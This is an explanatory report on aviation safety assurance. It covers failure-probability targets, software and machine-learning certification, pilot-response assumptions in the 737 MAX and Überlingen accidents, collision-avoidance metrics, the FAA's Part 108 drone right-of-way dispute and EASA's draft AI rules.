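Designers also have to look for failures that nobody has noticed, such as a backup that may have broken weeks before the crew needs it. If the backup fails once per 100,000 hours and a check every 100 hours would reveal the fault, the chance that it is already broken stays below about one in 1,000, which the FAA accepts as a limit for some hidden failures. The main system may then fail no more than once per million hours if the two together are to meet the target of no more than one failure per billion hours.

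Software errors do not fit this kind of calculation well, because a programming mistake is present in every copy from the start. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many states to test. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

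Much of this work is requirements tracing. An engineer might start with the requirement that the aircraft warn the remote pilot when it loses its traffic radar. She links it to more detailed requirements, to the code that implements them and to the tests that check the code. Another engineer can then follow the links in both directions to find requirements that have no test, and code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody intended. At Level A, engineers must also show that their tests exercised every condition in each of the code's decisions and that each condition could change the result by itself.

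None of this produces a failure rate. Level A describes how carefully people developed and checked the software. Nobody has shown experimentally that it leads to one failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could. The case that it does depends on experience with similar systems, so it is weaker when the technology or the task is new. Tracing also doesn't protect against a wrong requirement, because engineers may implement it perfectly.

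### The pilot in the safety analysis

Designers have to trust operators too. If a design's safety depends on the crew responding to a failure, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the aircraft provides the necessary indications, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Specialists may need to confirm this in a simulator or in flight.

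The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers may assume that the crew will complete the required action satisfactorily. They do not have to include a failure rate for crews.

Suppose that a fault occurs once per 100,000 hours and leads to a crash unless the pilot responds. If pilots always respond correctly, the fault may count only as major, and its rate is acceptable. If one pilot in 100 fails to respond, the crash rate is

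10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

or a hundred times the catastrophic limit. To meet that limit, no more than one pilot in 10,000 could get it wrong. In Skitka's flight task, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Professional pilots facing a loud warning should do far better, but one failure in 10,000 is a very demanding standard for anyone who is surprised.

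The FAA warns against substituting crew action for sound design, and asks engineers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In 2024 it also strengthened its guidance on documenting pilot response times, as Congress had instructed in a law passed after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the measured angle was too high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

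According to a 2019 NTSB report on Boeing's safety assessment, the company classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it by pulling back on the control column, trimming the aircraft with a thumb switch and, if necessary, turning off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing tested this movement in a simulator but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause it, so its pilots did not face the warnings that such a reading would also trigger.

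The classification determined how much redundancy the design needed. If engineers expected a false sensor reading once per 100,000 hours, a single sensor could meet the limit for a major failure but would exceed the limit for a hazardous failure by a factor of 100. For a catastrophic failure, the single-failure rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore helped to justify leaving out a comparison with the second sensor.

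On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, the stick shaker activated at about lift-off and kept falsely warning of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS, an automatic system that Boeing had not mentioned in the crew's manuals, pushed the nose down, and it did so again after each correction. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

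The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did know about MCAS when another false reading triggered it on 10 March 2019. They turned off the electric trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. Someone apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

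The pilots had to identify one problem among several alarms, some of them false, while the aircraft repeatedly pitched towards the ground. This was much harder than responding to a moving stabiliser in an otherwise normal simulator. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee also found that, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS operation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

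Investigators disagreed about how much the crews' actions contributed. The NTSB and the French BEA both accepted that MCAS was central to the Ethiopian accident, but objected that the Ethiopian report did not adequately address the crew's handling of speed and trim. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had experienced the same fault on the accident aircraft, turned off the motor and landed safely, so recovery was possible. But two of the three flights known to have had this failure crashed, and a safety analysis has to account for what ordinary crews are likely to do.

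MCAS did what its designers had specified, so perfect tracing from requirements to code would not have exposed the problem. Boeing later changed the system to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the measured angle became too high. The new design depends much less on the pilot diagnosing a fault quickly and correctly.

### Requirements written in data

Machine learning makes it harder to specify what the software should do. An engineer can require a camera-based aid, such as the one Siff described, to detect light aircraft, but can't write a complete rule for recognising one from pixels. So people label thousands of images, and training adjusts the model until its answers largely agree with the labels. The labelled images become part of the requirement. If few of them show aircraft against snow, the requirement has an undocumented gap.

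Tracing loses much of its value for a neural network, because engineers can't link any one of its millions of numerical settings to a particular requirement. Measuring which code the tests have run is also uninformative. A typical neural network performs nearly the same calculations whatever the image shows, so a single image may run almost all of the code.

Engineers can't test a trained model on every possible picture. A black-and-white image with one million pixels and 256 shades of grey has 256^1,000,000 versions, a number about 2.4 million digits long. Conventional software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but an engineer who reads the code may see that it treats every altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 feet alike, and can then test a few values in that range and at its edges. With a trained model, a small change in the picture can change the answer, so correct answers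 for two similar pictures don't guarantee a correct answer for a picture between them.

Reliable Robotics uses radar to detect traffic for its automated Caravan. In open air, the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so engineers can calculate that an aircraft's echo will be 16 times weaker at twice the range, and check this in flight. They have no comparable equation for predicting whether a neural network will recognise a distant Cessna. Radar performance is harder to predict near a mountain ridge, because the ground also returns echoes.

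EASA has made learning assurance one of the foundations of its guidance for learned systems. Engineers first define the conditions in which the model must work, then check that the data are accurate and cover those conditions. They record how they trained the model and test it on data kept separate from the training set. After converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, they check that it still performs properly. Learning assurance extends development assurance to errors in the data and the training, but neither produces a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

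Statistical tests can still provide useful evidence about more modest requirements. If a camera should miss no more than one aircraft in 1,000, engineers could support this with about 3,000 independent encounters and no misses. A 20-second video may contain 600 images of an aircraft, but it counts as only one encounter. The test also provides weaker evidence about conditions that are rare in the sample. If only 2% of the 3,000 encounters involve a low sun, a camera that detects the aircraft in all 60 of them could still miss nearly one in 20 whenever the sun is low.

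### Limiting what a learned function can do

Designers can exclude low sun from the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the function may be used. They then have less to demonstrate, but the aircraft or its operator has to detect when it is about to leave the domain. The restriction also makes the aircraft less commercially useful, since a cargo service would have to stop every sunny evening. Even a restricted domain can contain many combinations of conditions. For example, five conditions, such as light, cloud, background, distance and aircraft size, with four levels each, give 1,024 combinations. Testing each one with 3,000 encounters would take about three million in total. Simulated images could supply many of these if engineers show that the camera performs similarly on real ones.

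Another option is to let the learned function act only while a simpler monitor finds its behaviour safe. If a model plans the cargo aircraft's route, for example, a conventional program can compare each planned path with a terrain map and switch to a simple climb when the path gets too close to the ground. Auto GCAS does much the same for an F-16 pilot. Engineers can then concentrate their strictest development work on the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to analyse in detail.

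If the planner chooses a dangerous path once per 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such path in 1,000, dangerous paths get through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail on paths the planner gets wrong than on other paths. If both use the same faulty map, they may fail together. Engineers also face the same timing problem as the Auto GCAS team.

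Monitoring works less well for a camera used to detect other aircraft. A program can check whether a path crosses a mountain, but it cannot determine from an empty detection list whether the camera has missed an aircraft. It would need another source, such as radar or transponder replies, and some light aircraft have no transponder. If the other source is good enough to check the camera every time, the designer may not need the camera.

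In formal verification, engineers use mathematical proof to show that software satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined range, including inputs that were never tested. For the terrain monitor, they might prove that it always commands a climb when the calculated clearance falls below the minimum, though this would not show that the map was correct. For the camera, they might prove that small changes in brightness do not alter the answer for particular images. They cannot prove that it detects every light aircraft without a mathematical definition of what a light aircraft looks like, so formal verification suits the monitor better.

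### Testing software against a pilot's competence

When software takes over a pilot's decisions, designers could also ask whether it is as competent as the pilot it replaces. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that societies have certified human professionals since the medieval guilds. They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, for immediate reactions, explicit rules and more general principles, and considering how to certify each one.

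Conventional assurance would suit the reactions that keep the cargo aircraft level. Examiners could check its knowledge of the rules of the air as they check a student pilot's, for example by presenting it with converging traffic and asking which aircraft must give way. The hardest tests would involve conflicts between rules, such as when avoiding a collision would mean entering prohibited airspace.

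This approach is attractive in practice because aviation authorities already have syllabuses and flight tests that describe what a pilot must be able to do. Software could also take thousands of simulated flight tests, including emergencies too dangerous to try with a student. Fisher and colleagues observe that most existing standards offer little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. They also want certification to consider why a system acted as it did. In their example, a car might speed because it has the wrong speed limit or because it is avoiding an accident, and an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

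A human flight test works partly because examiners can assume general knowledge that the test doesn't cover. A student who handles three emergencies well probably also understands that smoke is dangerous and can tell a cow on the runway from a painted marking. Software may pass the same three tests without any of this knowledge. The examiner would therefore need to test abilities that nobody thinks to include in a human syllabus, and it is hard to know when the list of those abilities is complete.

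Copies of a program share its weaknesses. If one pilot misunderstands a rule, others can still apply it correctly, but a thousand aircraft running the same software could all make the same mistake. An update may fix one weakness and introduce another, so examiners would have to decide when to retest the software. Finding out why the software acted as it did is also difficult, because a learned model may contain no explicit belief or goal for an examiner to inspect.

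How safe the software must be is also disputed. Human pilots do not meet a one-in-a-billion standard for their own errors, so requiring it of software could exclude a system that is safer than the pilot it replaces. But the cargo aircraft's automation would take over the work of both the equipment and the pilot who catches its faults. In the 2013 working group's observations, crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on one ordinary flight in five, so software that matched a pilot only when everything worked would not replace the pilot's work in handling malfunctions.

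## What pilots of other aircraft need to rely on

The pilot of a light aircraft who meets an automated Caravan over New Mexico has probably had no training on it and can't tell whether its radar has detected her. Before she chooses a manoeuvre, she needs to know whether the Caravan will turn, climb or hold its course.

Cameron, McBride and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Airspaces of the Future*, argue that people should be able to tell who is operating a drone, what it is doing and why, and how it is flying, such as whether it follows a predicted path. A pilot with only seconds to react needs to know the drone's path, but not the reason for its flight. Pilots also have no easy way to ask for this information. Most drones in the United States must broadcast their identity and position, but Gupta, Bayen and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Technology and Policy Co-Design Considerations for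 the Safe and Transparent Use*, found that regulators had not defined a two-way channel. Such a channel could prevent some collisions, but it would add to pilots' radio work and crowd the available frequencies.

Airliners have had a partial solution since about 1990, because their collision-avoidance units coordinate the instructions they give.

### Coordinated manoeuvres

The usual equipment is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It acts on tau, the estimated time until two aircraft are closest (their distance apart divided by their closing speed). According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an aircraft above 20,000 feet gets a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds. The crew should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre, because the display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre. TCAS issues a resolution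 advisory at 35 seconds, when two airliners flying head-on at 460 knots each would still be about nine nautical miles apart.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, each unit transmits whether it will pass above or below the other aircraft, and the other unit selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address switches to the other. The designers assumed each crew would reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without waiting for permission from air traffic control.

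At that rate an aircraft moves 25 feet vertically every second, or 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height and one crew descends as instructed. If the other crew climbs, the aircraft will pass about 1,500 feet apart. If the other crew stays level, they will pass 750 feet apart. If the other crew also descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical separation will be zero, and the first crew would have been safer ignoring its advisory. Each crew therefore depends on people it doesn't know and cannot supervise to follow their own advisory.

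### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, and their routes crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich.

Only one controller was working in Zurich. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years, according to the *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. The controller did not know that technicians' work on the radar system had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The main telephone lines were out of service and the backup was faulty. He had to keep turning to a second screen and a second radio frequency to handle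 a delayed Airbus approaching another airport. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor, whom the BFU considers the pilot in command, told the pilot flying to descend. Just as the descent began, with about 36 seconds left, TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev crew and a descend command to the Boeing crew.

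A co-pilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. About six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column, perhaps because he was having doubts, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, and two seconds later the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

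The Boeing's captain followed his TCAS advisory at once, although his co-pilot was away from his seat, and descended faster when a further advisory required it. The crew reported their descent to Zurich 23 seconds after the first advisory, but the controller did not take in the message. He had turned back to the Airbus after seeing the Tupolev begin to descend, apparently believing he had solved the problem. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev crew received a TCAS advisory to climb faster, and their co-pilot again objected to the descent. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after each had descended about 1,100 feet. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

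The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. According to the FAA, both crews followed the procedures they had been taught, but those procedures conflicted. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions and called TCAS an additional instrument. The equipment maker's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, although it also said that pilots must follow resolution advisories. The Boeing operator based its manual on clearer guidance from the FAA.

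The Tupolev crew therefore did not show automation bias. They relied on a controller whose information was worse than that available to TCAS, because the controller had no automatic indication of the instructions TCAS had given either crew. The recording does not establish how much the Tupolev crew trusted TCAS in general, since a crew that trusted it fully might still have followed a manual that put the controller first. The Boeing crew followed TCAS as its designers intended, and died partly because of the other airline's manual.

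### Rules after the collision

A near miss in January 2001 had already exposed the same weakness. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then told the 747's crew to climb, but they kept descending, as did a DC-10 that was following its own TCAS advisory. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan stressed that crews should always comply with TCAS advisories in a recommendation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, but the recommendation arrived a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

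In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, effective that November. Under these procedures, pilots were not to manoeuvre against an advisory, and airlines had to include policy, instructions and training on collision avoidance in their operations manuals. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

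Version 7.1 of the TCAS software, published in 2008, can reverse its instructions in more of the situations where one aircraft follows another up or down. This makes a crew that follows its instructions less dependent on the other crew, but a reversal takes time and could fail if a crew changes its mind at the same moment. The new version also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

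The BFU also wanted controllers to receive advisories automatically. At Überlingen, the controller had to learn about them by radio, just when both crews were busiest.

### How often crews comply

Pilots do not always follow a rule, even when it is clear. Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), used radar recordings from the Boston area to compare pilots' responses with the response TCAS assumes. Only 13% reached 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

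The slow responses are less worrying than the opposite ones. A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond and then climbs at 1,000 feet per minute still gains about 420 feet in the remaining 25 seconds, more than half of what the designers intended. But if two crews each had an independent 24% chance of going the wrong way, at least one would do so in 42% of encounters. That figure is probably too high for two airliners on a collision course, because Kuchar and Drumm thought some pilots had seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. The compliance data also come from one busy area and predate version 7.1, so they can't show how well pilots comply now.

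A pilot tempted to ignore a TCAS advisory because she can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. Even if she has the right one, she cannot see which advisory TCAS has given the other crew. Shortly before the collision at Überlingen, the Tupolev's navigator said that the Boeing would pass beneath them.

Pilots may also hesitate because a controller has just told them something different, or because earlier advisories were unnecessary. In 1993, engineers revised TCAS mainly to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude. The year before, a representative of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the American airline pilots' union, had told Congress that pilots wanted a last-resort system in which they could have "complete confidence" and to which they would be required to respond. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre automatically, so the other crew's safety no longer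 depends on how quickly the pilot reacts, unless the pilot disconnects the autopilot.

TCAS gives a light-aircraft pilot much less than it gives an airliner's crew. If her transponder reports her altitude, an airliner can use TCAS to avoid her, but she gets no advisory and does not know which way the airliner will go.

### Putting a number on "well clear"

Flight rules tell pilots to stay well clear of other aircraft and leave them to judge the distance by eye. Engineers building detect-and-avoid systems need a number. RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, published one for larger uncrewed aircraft in 2017. Away from airports, two aircraft are no longer well clear if all of these are true:

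- their heights differ by no more than 450 feet;
- on their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally;
- they are already within 4,000 feet horizontally, or a modified version of tau has fallen to 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r·v)

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, v is the speed at which they are closing, and D is 4,000 feet. With simple tau, two aircraft flying almost side by side could be very close and still appear to have minutes left, because they are closing so slowly. Subtracting D² makes the time run out while they are still 4,000 feet apart.

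If the Caravan and a light aircraft approach each other head-on at a combined 250 knots (422 feet per second), modified tau reaches 35 seconds when they are about 15,800 feet, or 2.6 nautical miles, apart. By then the Caravan should already have manoeuvred, though the light-aircraft pilot may not have seen it yet. Manoeuvring this early helps her, because she can't turn into the path of an avoidance manoeuvre that has finished before she needs to act. A late manoeuvre is much harder for her to interpret.

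For small drones, the standards organisation ASTM uses a simpler boundary of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. Aircraft that cross either boundary can still be far from colliding. Engineers usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### The risk ratio

Engineers cannot fly thousands of real near collisions, so they simulate encounters with and without the detect-and-avoid system and calculate

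risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A ratio of 0 would mean that the system prevents every near collision. A ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference overall, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more near collisions than it prevents. It can cause one, for example, by turning an aircraft that would have passed safely behind the other.

Suppose a drone's collision avoidance system detects other aircraft only by receiving the positions they broadcast. In a million simulated encounters without the system, there are 1,000 near collisions, 800 with aircraft that broadcast and 200 with aircraft that do not. With the system, 60 of the 800 still happen, and its manoeuvres cause another 20.

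| Other aircraft | Without the system | With the system | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | 800 | 80 | 0.10 |
| Does not broadcast | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| All encounters | 1,000 | 280 | 0.28 |

If a collision-avoidance system prevents 90% of near collisions with aircraft that broadcast their position and none with aircraft that don't, its maker could truthfully claim 90% after simulating only aircraft that broadcast, or 72% after simulating traffic in which 80% of encounters are with such aircraft. A glider pilot without a transmitter would get no protection, and neither figure would show this. She needs the figure for aircraft like hers. ASTM's standard for small drones sets separate limits on the risk ratio, which is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. The limits are 0.18 for traffic that broadcasts and 0.30 for traffic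 that does not.

The ratio also does not measure how often near collisions happen. If a system has a ratio of 0.10 but the number of drone flights in the same airspace increases tenfold, other pilots will face as many near collisions as they did from the original flights without the system.

### What simulated encounters leave out

Many encounter models draw on radar recordings of past traffic. Radar often cannot detect aircraft flying low behind hills, so a model may contain too few crop-dusters and helicopters, which are the aircraft a delivery drone is likely to meet. The recordings also cannot show how pilots will behave around drones they have never encountered. A helicopter pilot who learns that drones usually give way may stop changing course for them, while another may turn sharply whenever she sees one.

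A simulation will miss encounters in which both aircraft turn the same way if it assumes that the other aircraft flies straight. It will also miss collisions like the one at Überlingen if it assumes that every crew responds perfectly to an advisory. Engineers can include slow or contrary responses, but they first have to measure them.

Aircraft that don't broadcast their position remain the largest practical difficulty. In February 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that most approved drone flights beyond the operator's sight relied heavily on ADS-B, a system that aircraft use to broadcast their satellite-derived position. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* notes that gliders, agricultural aircraft and some helicopters aren't required to transmit ADS-B signals. Operators often add cameras, microphones or ground radar, but many of the sensors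 under development are too heavy, too expensive or too prone to interference. Combining sensors could detect traffic that one sensor misses, but each added sensor reduces the cargo a small drone can carry.

### The American dispute over right of way

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would not cover the Caravan, which is much too heavy. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), the rule would apply to drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet above the ground.

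Its most contentious provision would give these drones the right of way over some aircraft with people aboard. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would have priority by default, but would have to give way if the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or another approved electronic device;
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports;
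- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- flying over the most densely populated category of area.

A glider pilot without a transmitter, flying low over farmland, would therefore have to give way to a delivery drone that she might not see in time. FAA guidance has long allowed 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. If she and the drone are closing at 100 knots, she has to notice it about 640 metres away. At that distance, a drone two metres across looks as small as a typical light aircraft does at 3.5 kilometres. Giving the drone priority changes who is legally at fault, but it doesn't prevent a collision if neither side can detect the other.

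The rule could still improve safety indirectly by encouraging more pilots to broadcast their position. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the FAA had also considered requiring ADS-B for all flights below 500 feet. That would have been simpler to apply and covered everyone who flies low, but it would also have imposed the expense on pilots who might never meet a drone.

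Many commenters on the proposal objected that priority would vary from place to place and cause confusion. The Überlingen collision partly supports this objection, because the two crews followed different rules about which instruction took priority. A pilot cannot see from the cockpit where one population category ends and another begins. The comparison is limited, because a drone could be programmed with all the exceptions and give way whenever it could not determine which aircraft had priority, though it can give way only to aircraft it has detected.

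### Who pays to be detected

Drone companies want a rule that lets them fly routinely. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, welcomed the proposed rule in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* as a replacement for the patchwork of waivers and exemptions that had limited the industry's growth. The head of Zipline, a drone delivery company, said that investors need to know what the rules will be, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The companies also argue, reasonably, that a small transmitter in each crewed aircraft makes it detectable at long range in haze or darkness, while every drone would need heavier and less dependable sensors to detect an aircraft that transmits nothing.

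Light-aircraft pilots object that they were using the airspace first and would have to buy equipment for the benefit of someone else's business. Their organisations have long wanted drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those without electronic equipment. EAA (2025), which represents many people who build and fly light aircraft, alerted its members to the right-of-way changes as soon as the proposal appeared. Another worry is how the FAA uses ADS-B data. A reader of AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* complained that pilots have no effective defence when the FAA uses this data to accuse them of breaking a rule. This is only one reader's view, but the FAA has asked for comments on anonymity.

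Airline pilots have less at stake below 400 feet, except near airports, where the proposal would keep their priority. ALPA has still argued for years that drones should give way to aircraft with people aboard and carry equipment for avoiding them. Airline pilots also have reason to care about the precedent, because a principle accepted for small drones could later extend to larger ones flying higher.

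The cheapest arrangement may not be the fairest. Suppose, using invented figures, that either 30,000 crewed aircraft need $500 transmitters, for a total of $15 million, or 20,000 drones need $5,000 sensors, for a total of $100 million. Transmitters cost $85 million less overall, but the aircraft owners pay for them and the drone companies avoid paying for sensors. The companies could buy every transmitter and still be $85 million better off. This would answer the complaint about cost, though not the one about surveillance. A pilot whose transmitter battery ran out would also be unprotected, whereas a drone with good sensors could still find her.

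Portable transmitters came up as an option in the FAA's meetings with drone manufacturers in January 2026. They would be easier to fit to a glider than permanently installed equipment. However, a pilot can forget to charge one, and may look out less carefully if she believes that every drone can detect her. She would then be complacent about automation that she does not operate and that would not alert her when it failed.

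More than half of the comments on the original proposal concerned right of way. The FAA reopened comments on the issue for two weeks, until 11 February 2026, and asked about electronic devices, their performance standards and how they might alert pilots. A government shutdown and this second round of comments delayed the rule past the president's February deadline. In July, the transport department's chief of staff said that what the public had seen was "very much what's coming", but he did not say whether the right-of-way provision would change.

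The FAA had still not issued the rule in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and that a 2024 law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it.

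## How regulation serves each group

The Part 108 dispute is unusual because it concerns the duties that drone operators and pilots in the same airspace have to each other. Most aviation rules place duties on the companies that build aircraft and the people who fly them. Residents and glider pilots benefit when those rules work, but they seldom see the evidence.

### Flight-deck and training rules for operators

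Since 2013, FAA rule 25.1302 has required manufacturers of airliners to design cockpit equipment around the tasks that crews perform with it. Any equipment behaviour that matters to the flight must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must have a way to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect them to make. EASA adopted its own version of the rule in 2007, and its *Regular update of CS-25* proposes changes to that version and other parts of the European standard for large aeroplanes.

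The rule came too late for the Boeing 777, which regulators approved in 1995 and whose HOLD mode surprised the Asiana crew. Airlines fly a type for decades, and manufacturers can often keep older features in new versions, so many pilots still work with equipment that never had to meet the rule.

Training rules can reach those pilots sooner. By 2019, US airlines had to train their pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed, to recover from a full stall and to fly departures and arrivals manually. The Air France 447 crew needed the first two of these skills. The FAA's 2022 advice on flight-path management also encourages airlines to teach monitoring as a skill and to give pilots regular chances to fly by hand.

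These exercises prepare pilots for automation that has clearly stopped working, but they are less useful when the automation seems to be working and is wrong. In the experiments with the simulated life-support system, students became better at catching the particular kind of failure they had trained on, so an exercise in unreliable airspeed probably does little to prepare pilots for a traffic display that omits an aircraft.

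### How Europe's AI proposal treats over-reliance

On 10 November 2025, EASA published draft rules for comment in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people as a team.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias. Its Article 14, which Waller quotes, calls for the people overseeing a high-risk system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes the system's provider responsible for enabling this awareness, and argue that it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support their argument. Skitka's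 students followed wrong advice less often after an explanation of automation bias, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

Waller notes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethics guidance to its human factors guidance. This seems a better place for it, because engineers can address it there alongside alerts, displays and workload, which affect how much people check the automation.

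*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from 120magl, an independent website for drone pilots, summarises the human-factors requirements. By its account, the specification on human-centred design (DS.AI.170) calls for an AI system to explain its output to the operator, support a shared awareness of the situation, let tasks move between human and machine, and help manage errors. A system could meet all four requirements and its operators could still accept most of its wrong advice.

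A regulator could ask for a direct test. The applicant would recruit trained operators, give each of them one planted failure, and count how many missed it or followed it. One failure each is enough, because the first is the one that matters in service. If none of n operators makes the error, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

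To support a claim that no more than one operator in ten would make an error, the applicant would need to test 29 operators and observe no errors. With the same condition, a claim of one in 100 would take 299 operators, and one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Testing 29 operators is an ordinary simulator campaign, but testing 30,000 is impossible, so a designer whose safety analysis relies on operators being that dependable should change the design.

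EASA shows some sympathy with this view in its September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question, but its value depends on whether regulators accept an engineer's opinion as an answer or insist on data from operators.

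### What regulators ask of designers

The AI-assurance part of the proposal concerns the machine. EASA told a training magazine, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep training and testing data independent. Once the system is in service, they would have to measure its performance, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. A certified system could not keep learning in operation, so the company would retrain it offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

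120magl describes how the proposal scales the assurance work to the risk. Engineers rate each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect on safety), and this rating and the hazard's likelihood determine an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. The specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn online, and combinations of machine learning and symbolic reasoning with a high safety impact. A learned aid that suggests radio frequencies would therefore be within scope, but a neural network with sole control of an aircraft would not. Excluding the hardest cases is sensible because nobody yet has a convincing way to show that a learned model fails less than once in a billion hours.

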